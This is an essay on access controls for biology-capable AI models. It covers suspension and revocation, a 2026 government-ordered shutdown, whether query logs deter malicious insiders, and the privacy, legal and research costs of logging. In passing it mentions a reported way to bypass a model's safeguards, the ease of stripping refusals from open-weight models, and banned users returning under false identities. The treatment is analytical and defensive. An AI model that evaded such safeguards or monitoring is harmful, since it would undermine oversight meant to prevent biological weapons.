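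If the harm a suspension would prevent is 99 times the harm it would do to an innocent user, suspension is justified once the probability of misuse exceeds 1%. A week's suspension could therefore be right even though the user is almost certainly innocent. The same reasoning doesn't justify permanent revocation on such weak evidence. Once a suspension has stopped the model's answers, revoking access immediately rather than after an investigation prevents almost no further harm, and it harms an honest lab far more than a week's suspension does.

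A developer could suspend access immediately and tell the institution the same day, giving a general reason such as "queries outside the approved purpose". Someone who did not make the decision to suspend could hear the research lab's explanation within a few days. Institutions have 24 hours to report a problem to OpenAI, so it would be fair to give OpenAI 24 hours to explain a suspension to them.

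No developer could do this for every account it closes, since Anthropic alone closed 11.4 million in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026). In a trusted-access programme, however, the developer already knows whom to phone about an account.

### The shutdown of June 2026

A laboratory can also lose access because of a government order, even if neither the laboratory nor the developer chose this. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its other models stayed on.

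A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and disputed that this justified recalling a model with millions of users.

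The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under these controls, letting a foreign colleague use a restricted technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. A university lab in Boston with a German postdoc and a Chinese doctoral student would have had to stop both from using the model, whether directly or through internal software that sent requests to it. Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality, which would probably have meant checking the citizenship of millions of people over a weekend.

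Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Customers had been without the models for up to 19 days. The government still had not explained the order to the company, according to Zafar.

The order was about hacking, and Anthropic's biology access programme began later, with Mythos 5.1, so no vetted biologists lost elevated access for misconduct in this case. But a laboratory that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access however well it had behaved, and appealing to Anthropic would not have helped because the company did not control the decision. A similar order today would also cut off the vetted biologists who use Mythos.

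A laboratory can prepare for losing access with little effort. The National Law Review advises companies to find every internal tool that calls an affected model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically. It also makes sense for a scientist to keep local copies of scripts and protocols, record which model produced each result, and check in advance whether a less restricted model can do the work. A less restricted model won't be able to handle the questions that led the lab to apply for elevated access.

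### What revocation cannot undo

The customer in the orthopoxvirus case had a complete grant application after about an hour. If the same thing had happened in a vetted programme, an institution could have reported it well within OpenAI's 24-hour deadline and still been too late to stop the answers. The bird flu researcher had weeks of analysis before Anthropic acted.

A user can also turn answers into tools that work without the model. In the same misuse report, Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned the group's accounts, it had already built simulation software that ran offline. A biologist could similarly build scripts for analysing sequences that run without the model.

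A user who loses access may come back. The operator in the chikungunya case returned within days and was soon using accounts under new identities. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and watch for new ones, but someone who gives a false name can evade a ban that depends on knowing their real one.

Banned scientists should find it harder to return to a trusted-access programme, because they would need another institution to vouch for them. They could still return, since scientists change jobs and a new employer may never hear about the ban. Another developer may not hear about it either. Anthropic told other companies about the chikungunya platform, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a shared list of scientists who have lost elevated access. Such a list would close this gap, but it could also end an innocent person's career, so it should include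 only confirmed cases and allow people to challenge their entries.

After a serious case of misuse, the institution has more left to do than the developer. It can read its own transcripts to find out what the scientist learned. It can then check the freezers, recent orders for materials and who holds keys to the laboratory, because that knowledge is much less dangerous if the scientist can't get hold of the virus.

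## Whether the conditions deter insiders

Suppose a virologist with approved access is considering using the model to plan something harmful. If she gives up the idea because she expects someone to read the log, the log has deterred her. If she goes ahead and a reviewer notices, the log has helped detect the misuse but not deterred it. If the model refuses to answer, or the developer has already closed her account, the developer has denied her the means, whatever she intended.

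A log that users don't know about can detect misuse but can't deter it. A notice saying that specialists review every session might deter people even if nobody reads the sessions, at least until they find out. Deterrence matters most when misuse is usually detected after the user has the answer, as with GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### When the threat outweighs the gain

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of costs and benefits, an approach that the criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, traces to Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. Let *p* be the chance of being caught, as the insider sees it, and *S* the penalty. Let *G* be what the insider gains by using the monitored model instead of the next best route to the same end. The threat deters when:

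*p* × *S* > *G*

Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Gain | Penalty | Perceived chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5% | 5 | No |
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 (a lost account) | 100% | 5 | No |

If misuse is worth 10 to an insider, a penalty of 100 deters them only when they think the chance of being caught is above 10%. Losing an account worth 5 would not deter them even if they were certain to be caught. A developer controls little beyond the account, so most of the penalty has to come from employers, funders and courts. Identity checks therefore help to deter insiders as well as screen them, because they link the account to a person with a job to lose.

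The formula assumes that insiders keep the gain even if they are caught, which is realistic for information. But if the institution catches the insider early enough to stop the project, the insider also loses the gain, and the threat deters when *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*). In the lost-account case, this threshold is 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%, so a penalty that could not deter on its own can do so if detection is likely enough and fast enough.

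The perceived chance of punishment is usually lower than the chance that software flags a query, because punishment requires several steps. Nagin makes this point about courts, where an offender has to be arrested, prosecuted, convicted and sentenced. In an access programme, a classifier has to flag the query, a reviewer has to recognise it as misuse, and the institution has to agree. If an insider thinks each step has an even chance, the overall chance is 12.5%, just enough to deter in the example with a penalty of 100. A fourth step with the same odds would cut it to about 6%, which is too low to deter.

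Some insiders don't fit the deterrence model. An insider who expects to die in the attack may not care about losing a career. A scientist whose institute wants the weapon faces no penalty from the employer and may be promoted.

### Certainty and severity

Nagin reviewed decades of research on crime and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors sought much longer federal sentences for gun crimes, with no apparent effect on homicides. In Florida, punishments become much harsher when a defendant turns 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, people facing a third-strike sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, although imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably cost more than the avoided crimes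 were worth.

The evidence that certainty deters is stronger. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Nagin suggests that being caught matters so much partly because of informal penalties, such as disapproval from friends and family and the loss of a job or reputation. An arrest can bring these on whatever the eventual sentence. This probably applies strongly to scientists. A virologist suspected of weapons work could lose collaborators and grants long before any trial, so the threat of exposure may already be severe enough without harsher contract terms. But Nagin also points out that the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. He draws this from a study of unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got people to pay.

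Other parts of Nagin's review are less encouraging for access programmes. After German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Misusing a model is more like fraud than robbery, because it happens out of sight and looks like ordinary work. Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops a crime before it starts, and he found little evidence that faster responses or better investigations help deter crime. A specialist who reads a log a week later is more like an investigator. A reminder of the approved purpose at the start of each session would be more like a visible police presence, but people would soon stop reading it.

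Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that certainty matters most but stresses that the effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, the perceived risk of drug use explained only about 5% of the variation in who used drugs. Most people who obey a rule may do so for reasons that have little to do with the chance of being caught. That is reassuring about scientists in general, but it means monitoring may change the behaviour of only a few.

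### Warning emails in a hospital

Hospital staff are a closer comparison than street criminals because, like the scientists, they have legitimate access to a system that they can misuse. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre's monitoring system detected them between January and July 2018. It emailed 219 of them on the night it detected them, saying that they had opened a record without a known work reason and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

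Only 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again during the study, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning worked without immediate punishment. In the model, the email probably raised employees' estimate of *p* from near zero to near certainty.

This effect is huge, but two problems with the paper call for caution. Jiang and colleagues call it a nonrandomised trial but also say that the employees who got emails were "randomly selected". The difference matters because random selection would make the two groups comparable. The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another paper. Neither problem changes the basic counts, and a gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be luck.

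The bigger limitation is that the misconduct in the trial differs from the misuse these conditions are meant to deter. Of the 326 repeat violations by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as the first, which suggests that staff were keeping an eye on a particular relative, colleague or acquaintance. Some may have thought it harmless. The trial also shows only that warnings stop people from repeating a violation, since every employee in it had already broken the rule once. A single violation may be enough to cause serious harm if it involves a biological weapon.

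The result is still useful for less serious breaches. If a member of the influenza group asks about live virus and gets a same-day message saying the request seems to be outside the approved purpose, the group will probably stop or update its paperwork. But developers should send automatic warnings only for minor breaches, because a warning would also tip off an attacker.

### Theft alerts in restaurants

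In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied a more deliberate kind of misconduct, theft by restaurant servers. A server can, for example, take payment for a drink, move the drink to another table's bill on the computer and pocket the difference. The study covered 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed software to detect such theft. Each week the software sent the manager a report naming the servers responsible.

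The restaurants installed the software at different times, depending on where the vendor's installers were working and not on how much theft there was. This let the researchers compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the software on older sales data, so the researchers could measure theft from before the managers knew about it.

Theft that the software could identify fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The effect grew over the first three months, though the researchers could not observe every restaurant for that long. Managers rarely fired anyone, partly because they would have had to replace much of their staff. Most managers seem to have told their servers about the software, and the same servers then stole less. Pierce and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which call centres checked more of their workers'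 reports of donations, and some workers made up fewer donations.

These results support monitoring, since ordinary employees changed their behaviour without mass dismissals. But more than three-quarters of the identifiable theft continued. The software reported only theft too blatant for an employee to explain away, so subtler theft may have continued too. Total revenue rose by about $2,975 a week, which suggests that staff either worked harder at selling or stopped a lot of theft that the software had missed, but the data don't show which.

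### From petty theft to planned attacks

There seem to be no published studies of whether logging, review or the threat of revocation deters misuse in AI access programmes. The evidence has to come from other settings, and it applies least well to the misuse that people worry about most.

Petty misconduct is often a matter of temptation, and a small risk of embarrassment is enough to stop a nurse from opening a neighbour's record or a server from taking money from the till. Someone planning a biological attack has thought about it for months and will probably have read the retention policy. They may expect a much larger gain, in their own terms, and will put more effort into looking ordinary. Deterrence stops the least committed people first, so those who remain are likely to be the most dangerous.

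A restaurant can tolerate the theft that remains after a 22% reduction. For a biosecurity programme, a 22% reduction in planned attacks would be well worth having, since each attack could kill many people, but nobody could rely on it as the main protection.

A trial could not easily measure the effect on such attacks. Suppose one laboratory in a thousand has someone planning serious misuse in a given year. A one-year trial with 500 laboratories under strict monitoring and 500 under light monitoring would then average half a case per group even if monitoring deterred no one, which is far too few to compare.

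A developer could test whether the conditions reduce minor breaches. It could choose at random which laboratories get a same-day notice after an out-of-scope query, then count further out-of-scope queries over the next three months. That would show whether notices keep honest laboratories within their stated purpose. If they do, reviewers would have fewer innocent mismatches to read. The test would provide very little evidence about whether the conditions deter a determined attacker.

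### The anthrax letters

The best-known case of suspected insider misuse in biology shared some features with a modern access programme, including a vetted scientist and an electronic record of his movements. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins alone sent the anthrax letters. Ivins was a researcher at USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, and had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. According to the department, he feared that his vaccine programme was about to end, and the attacks revived it. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

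Investigators matched the spores genetically to a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after. They then checked who had entered the rooms where he kept it. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent less than nine hours there outside normal working hours. In September he spent more than 31, about 25 times his earlier monthly average. He worked there alone on each of the three evenings before the period in which the first letters were posted. He told investigators that he went there to get away from a difficult home life. His notebooks recorded some brief checks on mice but no experiment that explained the long nights.

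The Department of Justice calls the door records "invaluable", but they became useful years too late. The investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work, and investigators identified the flask as the source only in 2007. If Ivins was guilty, the records also did not deter him. He may have assumed that nobody would question an anthrax researcher for being in the laboratory at night.

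The scientific evidence is weaker than the department's summary suggests. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports a National Research Council committee's finding that the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources. The FBI had not, for example, fully explored whether the same mutations could have arisen independently. The committee made no finding on whether Ivins was guilty. *Anthrax* (2014), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that the genetic tests were generally sound but that the FBI had no overall framework to standardise them.

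The committee's doubts also affect what can be inferred from the door records. According to a passage of its report quoted by the blog emptywheel, the committee saw no scientific basis for estimating how long the preparation took, which could have been two or three days or several months. Ivins's long nights in the room in September fit well with a few days' work but explain much less if the work took months. His hours were suspicious in either case, but the log could show only that he was there.

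### What a query log would have added

If Ivins had had elevated access to a model in 2001, and OpenAI or Anthropic had kept the logs, the most useful entry would have been any question about turning anthrax spores into a dry powder. The Department of Justice says treaties forbid making such a powder, and his work on vaccine tests gave him no evident reason to make it. A reviewer who knew his stated purpose could have asked him to explain the question the next day.

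The log would also have shown when he was working. A late-night session alone means little, since scientists often work odd hours before a deadline. But if someone had compared the door records with the query log and the laboratory notebook, they might have seen many hours in the laboratory with no project to explain them.

A query log would have missed most of the rest. According to the Department of Justice, Ivins was one of very few anthrax researchers in the country who could make such pure spores, so he may not have needed to ask a model anything. If he had asked about purification, the question would have looked routine, because he purified spores for vaccine studies. The log also would not have recorded anyone taking material from the flask or driving to Princeton, New Jersey, to post the letters. Investigators later found that 14 withdrawals from before the attacks, some of them by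 other researchers, were missing from the flask's own record.

It probably wouldn't have revealed Ivins's state of mind either, because he described his psychological problems in emails to people he knew. A panel later found that his psychiatric history would have barred him from a secret-level clearance, and that background investigators never interviewed a psychiatrist he had named, according to CBS News. Some people do confide in chatbots, but a reviewer looking for weapons work would then also have to read about scientists' private troubles, very few of which lead to violence.

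Records can also mislead investigators. Before Ivins, the FBI took an interest in Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher, and by August 2002 this was widely known. He had had access to the same strain of anthrax and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against it, though he had an infection that explained them. The FBI eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Access records therefore helped to clear Hatfill and incriminate Ivins, but both inferences depend on the FBI having identified the right flask.

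Query logs are most useful to reviewers when the user has a lot to learn, because that user has to ask the model many revealing questions, whereas an expert might ask none. Trusted-access programmes select for expertise, so the most skilled insiders may also leave the least evidence in the logs.

### Moving to an open-weight model

An insider who worries about being logged can use an unlogged model instead. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, according to Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. Removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. Guerra thinks many capable actors could get a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals.

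This is a serious problem for deterrence, as the model above shows. Suppose the monitored model's help is worth 12 to an insider. If an open-weight model's help is worth 2, the insider gains 10 by using the monitored one, as in the earlier table, and deterring that use denies them most of the benefit. If the open-weight model's help is worth 11, the gain is only 1. With a penalty of 100, the insider will switch to the open-weight model if they think the risk of being penalized is above 1%. They then still get 11 of the 12, and the developer's log contains no sign of misuse.

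The value of the conditions therefore depends on the capability gap between the restricted model and the open-weight one. The relevant gap is in how much each model helps with the particular dangerous task, which general test scores measure poorly. An open-weight model might answer questions about the published literature nearly as well and still be much worse at working out why an experiment failed. RAND's finding suggests that the gap may already be small for some tasks. If it stays large for others, an insider who switches to an open-weight model will make more mistakes and lose time. If open-weight models reach the level of today's restricted models within a year, the conditions on those restricted models will have delayed misuse by about a year.

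Evidence on whether people would switch models is mixed. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report used two weaker models because the stronger ones blocked the work, so at least one scientist was willing to accept less help. Research on policing points the other way. Nagin reports that when police concentrated on high-crime places, crime did not noticeably move to the surrounding streets, and in some studies it fell there too. But downloading a model is easier than moving a crime to another street, and someone planning an attack is more likely to make the effort than someone acting on impulse. Running a large model takes powerful hardware or rented servers, though many laboratories have one or the other.

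Feldman and colleagues worry that banned users could similarly move from one company to another, so they propose a shared list of banned users. They would also let providers cut off whole institutions that repeatedly vouch for people who misuse access. The penalty would then be much greater than losing one account, which would give colleagues a stronger reason to intervene. However, a shared list can't stop anyone from running a model they have already downloaded.

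RAND's August 2026 report recommends nine measures that provide several layers of defence, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens 2026) in Axios. They fall into four groups: restricting access to dangerous information, keeping the materials for a weapon out of the wrong hands, spotting misuse early, and responding quickly to an attack and tracing who did it. The last group includes public-health preparedness, which RAND treats as a deterrent. If hospitals can contain an outbreak quickly, an attacker has less to gain from starting one. Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme, whereas early detection and attribution might.

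Layered safeguards are a better basis for policy than hoping that insiders won't find an open-weight model, because several layers still work after they do. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous sequence whichever model helped design it, and investigators can trace an attack without a query log.

But one layer, DNA screening, is weaker against insiders than against anyone else. It can't keep a virus from a scientist whose laboratory already has it, just as it would have done nothing about the anthrax spores in flask RMR-1029. The institution has to protect the material by counting vials, recording every withdrawal and asking about unexplained nights in the laboratory. These controls still apply if a scientist switches to an unmonitored model at home, because the virus is kept at work.

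## What the conditions cost research

Conditions designed for the rare dishonest scientist mostly burden honest ones. A virologist who uses a logged model leaves a copy of her unpublished ideas on servers she doesn't control, and one whose employer isn't approved may not get the model at all.

### Unpublished ideas

A laboratory's queries can reveal a drug candidate months before the patent application, or a failed experiment whose result would save a competitor a year. If the queries leak, a company's owners lose money, while at a university the main loser may be a doctoral student whose thesis depends on publishing first. Partners can lose too. If a hospital shared trial results under a confidentiality agreement, pasting them into a model could breach it even if nobody ever reads the log.

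Trade secrets should usually keep their legal protection. US law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Sharing it with a supplier that has promised confidentiality normally meets that standard. Pasting it into a personal account is harder to defend, because consumer terms tend to have weaker confidentiality commitments.

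Patents raise a different problem, because an invention must be new when the inventor applies, and even the inventor's own disclosure can spoil that. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention isn't new if it was already available to the public, but telling someone who must keep it confidential normally doesn't count. US law has a similar test but also gives inventors a year to file after they disclose an invention themselves, and Europe has no such general grace period. A company that asks a model about a new molecule under a contract with a confidentiality clause therefore probably keeps its right to a patent in both places. If the log then leaked, a European applicant might have to rely on a narrow exception for abusive disclosures, which covers only the six months before filing. A cautious company would therefore file before uploading the structure.

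A safety flag can also expose unpublished work to people outside the developer. Anthropic's September misuse report described scientists' grant applications and research plans. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the company shared its findings with governments and industry partners. Anthropic left out the names, but a chikungunya specialist might still recognise a rival's project. A vetted laboratory should ask who would receive its work if a classifier wrongly flagged it.

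### A supplier with its own laboratory

Confidentiality matters more if the supplier could use the scientists' ideas in its own research. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed that the company does physical experiments in its own laboratory, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. But in July, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026) had reported that Anthropic had announced its own preclinical drug programmes for neglected diseases.

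Anthropic does not run clinical trials, partly because it doesn't want to compete with customers such as Genentech and Novo Nordisk, according to Qubit's *Biológiai kísérletekre alkalmas laboratóriumot nyitott az Anthropic, ahol az AI ötleteit tesztelhetik* (2026). This reassures drug companies more than university groups in basic biology, because the new laboratory works in that field too.

The laboratory's first published result led to a dispute. Anthropic used about 950 AI agents to search a DNA database for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Within 21 hours, one agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had studied the same system for four years and shared unpublished drafts about it with Claude. *Did Anthropic’s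 artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Irish Times, describes the evidence on both sides.

Mestre's records seem to show that he used Claude extensively in this research, and another scientist confirmed knowing about the work for years. Mestre also says his group had analysed the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents used, and had told Claude the results. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

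Anthropic's account is plausible. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so some of the work may already have been public. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the underlying enzyme, and it claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre told CNN that he cannot prove Anthropic took his work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than they have acknowledged.

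The case is therefore good evidence that a customer who suspects a developer of using their ideas has no way to find out, though it does little to show that the developer used them. OpenAI faced a similar complaint when it claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematics problem that a leading mathematician had been working on with its models.

Anthropic's own rules keep customer logs from its biologists by limiting and recording who reads retained data. In June, iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the company had also promised not to train on the data it retains from Mythos-class models. Personal accounts, such as the private one Mestre used, may have less protection, because since 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms have let it train on chats if the user's settings allow it.

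Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company built "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments". Many companies would separate the people who train the product from those who run experiments. If customer data entered the biology training by mistake, some of the people handling it would be the customers' scientific rivals.

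Banks have a similar conflict when one department knows about a merger and another trades shares, and they manage it by controlling and recording who can see what. Anthropic could bar laboratory staff from the systems that hold customer data and pay an outside auditor to compare the log of who opened transcripts with the laboratory's staff list. The auditor would not need to read any transcripts, and the barrier would not weaken detection because safety reviewers could work as before. Checking that no customer data entered the training set would take a separate, harder audit.

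Scientists can also disclose ideas outside the query log. Researchers who accept free credits from Anthropic's AI for Science programme must take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may keep and study the interview transcripts. In an interview, a researcher might mention an unpublished result that they would never type into a chatbot.

### When a court wants the logs

A court can demand a log even if a confidentiality clause covers it. In their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to reproduce their articles, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting it. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

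The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. A district judge upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026 the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats.

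A biology laboratory using the API on default settings would have had its queries stored for months because of a lawsuit over newspaper articles. This probably did little harm to scientists, since the publishers' lawyers had no interest in virology. But a laboratory that had promised a partner to delete everything within 30 days could not have kept that promise.

Logs held by the customer, such as a university, carry their own legal risk. An opponent in a patent dispute can demand them from the university directly, and a state university may also get requests under public-records laws, though many of those laws exempt unpublished research. The longer the university keeps its transcripts, the more there is to demand. Keeping no transcripts is the surest protection, but it leaves an auditor nothing to read. Transcripts can also help a scientist, because a dated record of a conversation is good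 evidence of who had an idea first.

### Patients' data and scientists' data

Some biomedical queries contain information about patients. OpenAI accepts this data only under a separate agreement. Its guide for customers with that agreement says patient data may not go into personal ChatGPT accounts, ChatGPT Business or the cloud version of Codex. Patient data may not go into support requests either, so a scientist who reports a bug must first remove the patient's details from any screenshot.

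API customers with patient data must currently use one of OpenAI's reduced-logging settings. By default they may use the setting only for patient data, so a hospital needs OpenAI's written approval to route a confidential drug project through it.

OpenAI may withdraw the setting and end the agreement on patient data if its safety classifications suggest persistent or material violations. Metadata-only logging protects the patients' privacy, but makes it harder for an honest virology group to clear itself if its ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier.

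The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, gives health and genetic data extra protection. A hospital needs a legal basis for sending such data to a developer, a contract that limits what the developer does with it, and safeguards if the data leaves Europe. The hospital must also delete identifiable data it no longer needs. A 30-day safety log is easier to justify under that rule than six years of transcripts. The log is also personal data about the scientist, because it records what a named person asked and when, so the scientist can generally ask for a copy.

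Laboratories can avoid much of this by removing patients' identities before they send anything. A reviewer looking for weapons work rarely needs to know which patient a blood sample came from, so removing identities makes such work almost no harder to detect. Genomes are an exception, because a genome can identify a person without a name attached. Laboratories can keep genomes on their own computers and send the model only summary results.

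### A target for thieves

Logs from elevated access contain answers that the public model refuses to give. Someone who stole the logs would get those answers without vetting, and would also learn which laboratories work on which pathogens.

A large AI developer can leave its logs exposed through an elementary mistake. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing chat histories. The case did not involve elevated access, and American developers may protect their logs better.

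Keeping logs for longer increases the number of queries a thief could steal. A programme that logs 20,000 queries a day would hold 600,000 under a 30-day retention rule and about 44 million if it kept everything for six years.

Moving the logs to customers makes each store smaller, but not necessarily safer. Imagine 100 laboratories whose logs sit in one central store with a 1% chance of a breach each year. Now give each laboratory its own store, and suppose that universities are worse at security, so that each store has a 3% chance:

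| | One central store | 100 separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given laboratory's log leaks in a year | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that at least one log leaks | 1% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 leak | 1% | Almost zero |

These numbers are invented, and the 95% assumes that breaches are independent. If universities were as careful as the developer, the chance of at least one leak would still be 63%. Separate stores are therefore better if the main worry is one huge leak, but worse if an attacker would need only a single virology group's log.

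Encryption helps in either case, unless the thief also gets the key. A developer could also delete the most dangerous answers as soon as a specialist has cleared them and keep only their hashes.

### Whether scientists hold back

People may stop asking some questions if they know someone may read them. The best-known evidence comes from *Chilling Effects* (2016), in which the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. He chose the articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media, and compared traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance.

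Views had been rising and reached about 3 million a month just before the disclosures. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of roughly 27%, and the upward trend did not resume. Traffic to the less sensitive articles Penney looked at did not fall in the same way.

Penney had only total page views, so he couldn't tell who stopped reading, why, or whether they found the information elsewhere. News events also affect how many people look up terrorism. A member of the public loses little by skipping an article out of caution, while a virologist may need the answer to do her job. She has also agreed to the review and knows its purpose. Penney's study makes self-censorship among scientists plausible, but his 27% figure can't be applied to them.

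The Mestre dispute provides some testimony from scientists who use AI. Mestre said he was winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that many scientists may now think twice before entering unpublished results. Both men were talking about losing credit for their work. A scientist might also hold back for fear that a reviewer will misread a question about transmission. Keeping the logs from the developer's biologists would help with the fear of losing credit, while a promise that a person will hear the scientist's explanation before revoking access would help with the fear of being misread.

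Self-censorship is hard to separate from deterrence because a monitoring notice that discourages a malicious insider can also discourage honest researchers. If one user in 10,000 is planning harm, and the notice leads 1% of the others to drop a legitimate project, the programme loses about 100 such projects for each malicious user it might deter. Preventing a pandemic could justify that loss, but the developer should know how large it is.

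When a developer changes its logging rules, it could measure whether logging had kept scientists from asking questions. It could move 100 laboratories to customer-held log storage in random order and count how many sensitive but approved questions each one asked before and after. If the count rose after the move, scientists had probably been holding back. The developer would need only classifier counts, so nobody would have to read the queries.

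### Scientists without the right account

In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan complains that OpenAI blocked a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist pays for a personal account and can't apply for trusted access because the university has no institutional account. Another poster fears the rules will further disadvantage scientists in Brazil, who already have less equipment and computing power. A doctoral student in the United States reports being cut off from half of their work.

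Nobody has verified these posters, and satisfied people don't start such threads, so the thread can't be used to estimate how many scientists are affected. But OpenAI's rules confirm the main complaint. The company approves organisations for GPT-Rosalind and limits its academic plan to laboratories at US universities. It could show the scale of the problem by publishing how many applications it receives and approves from each country.

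*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 update removed most of the biology blocks on its public model but kept them for dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most biologists therefore need elevated access less than before, but virologists and toxicologists still depend on it.

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 seats to scientists around the world for a year, with standard seats free and larger ones at $15 a month. These seats lower the price of using the models but don't unlock the blocked biology. Anthropic also judges applicants for its free research credits partly on whether they are attached to a research institution, which again puts independent scientists at a disadvantage.

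Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has a route for individuals that a biology programme could copy. Independent researchers with a record of reporting software vulnerabilities may qualify for its lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer applicants within days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). They are not eligible for the next tier, which can be a serious limit. On a test of multistage cyber operations, the model completed 4 of 50 trials with the lowest tier's safeguards and 34 of 50 with the next tier's. A low biology tier for individuals might similarly let a model answer the question about acidity but still block most of a virologist's harder work.

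The doctoral student on the forum proposes a yearly check of a scientist's background, publications and field. This is reasonable, but an individual has no employer to notice odd behaviour in the laboratory or keep an independent log. To give independent scientists access, the developer would have to keep the log itself and monitor them more closely.

Refusing scientists fuller access can also make misuse harder to detect. The virologist in Taiwan says the policy is forcing a switch to other AI services, where there may be no logs that anyone reviews.

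### Ways to review without reading

Developers can reduce many of these costs by exposing less of each conversation to people. Every method makes some kind of misuse harder to find:

| Method | What it protects | What it costs in detection |
|---|---|---|
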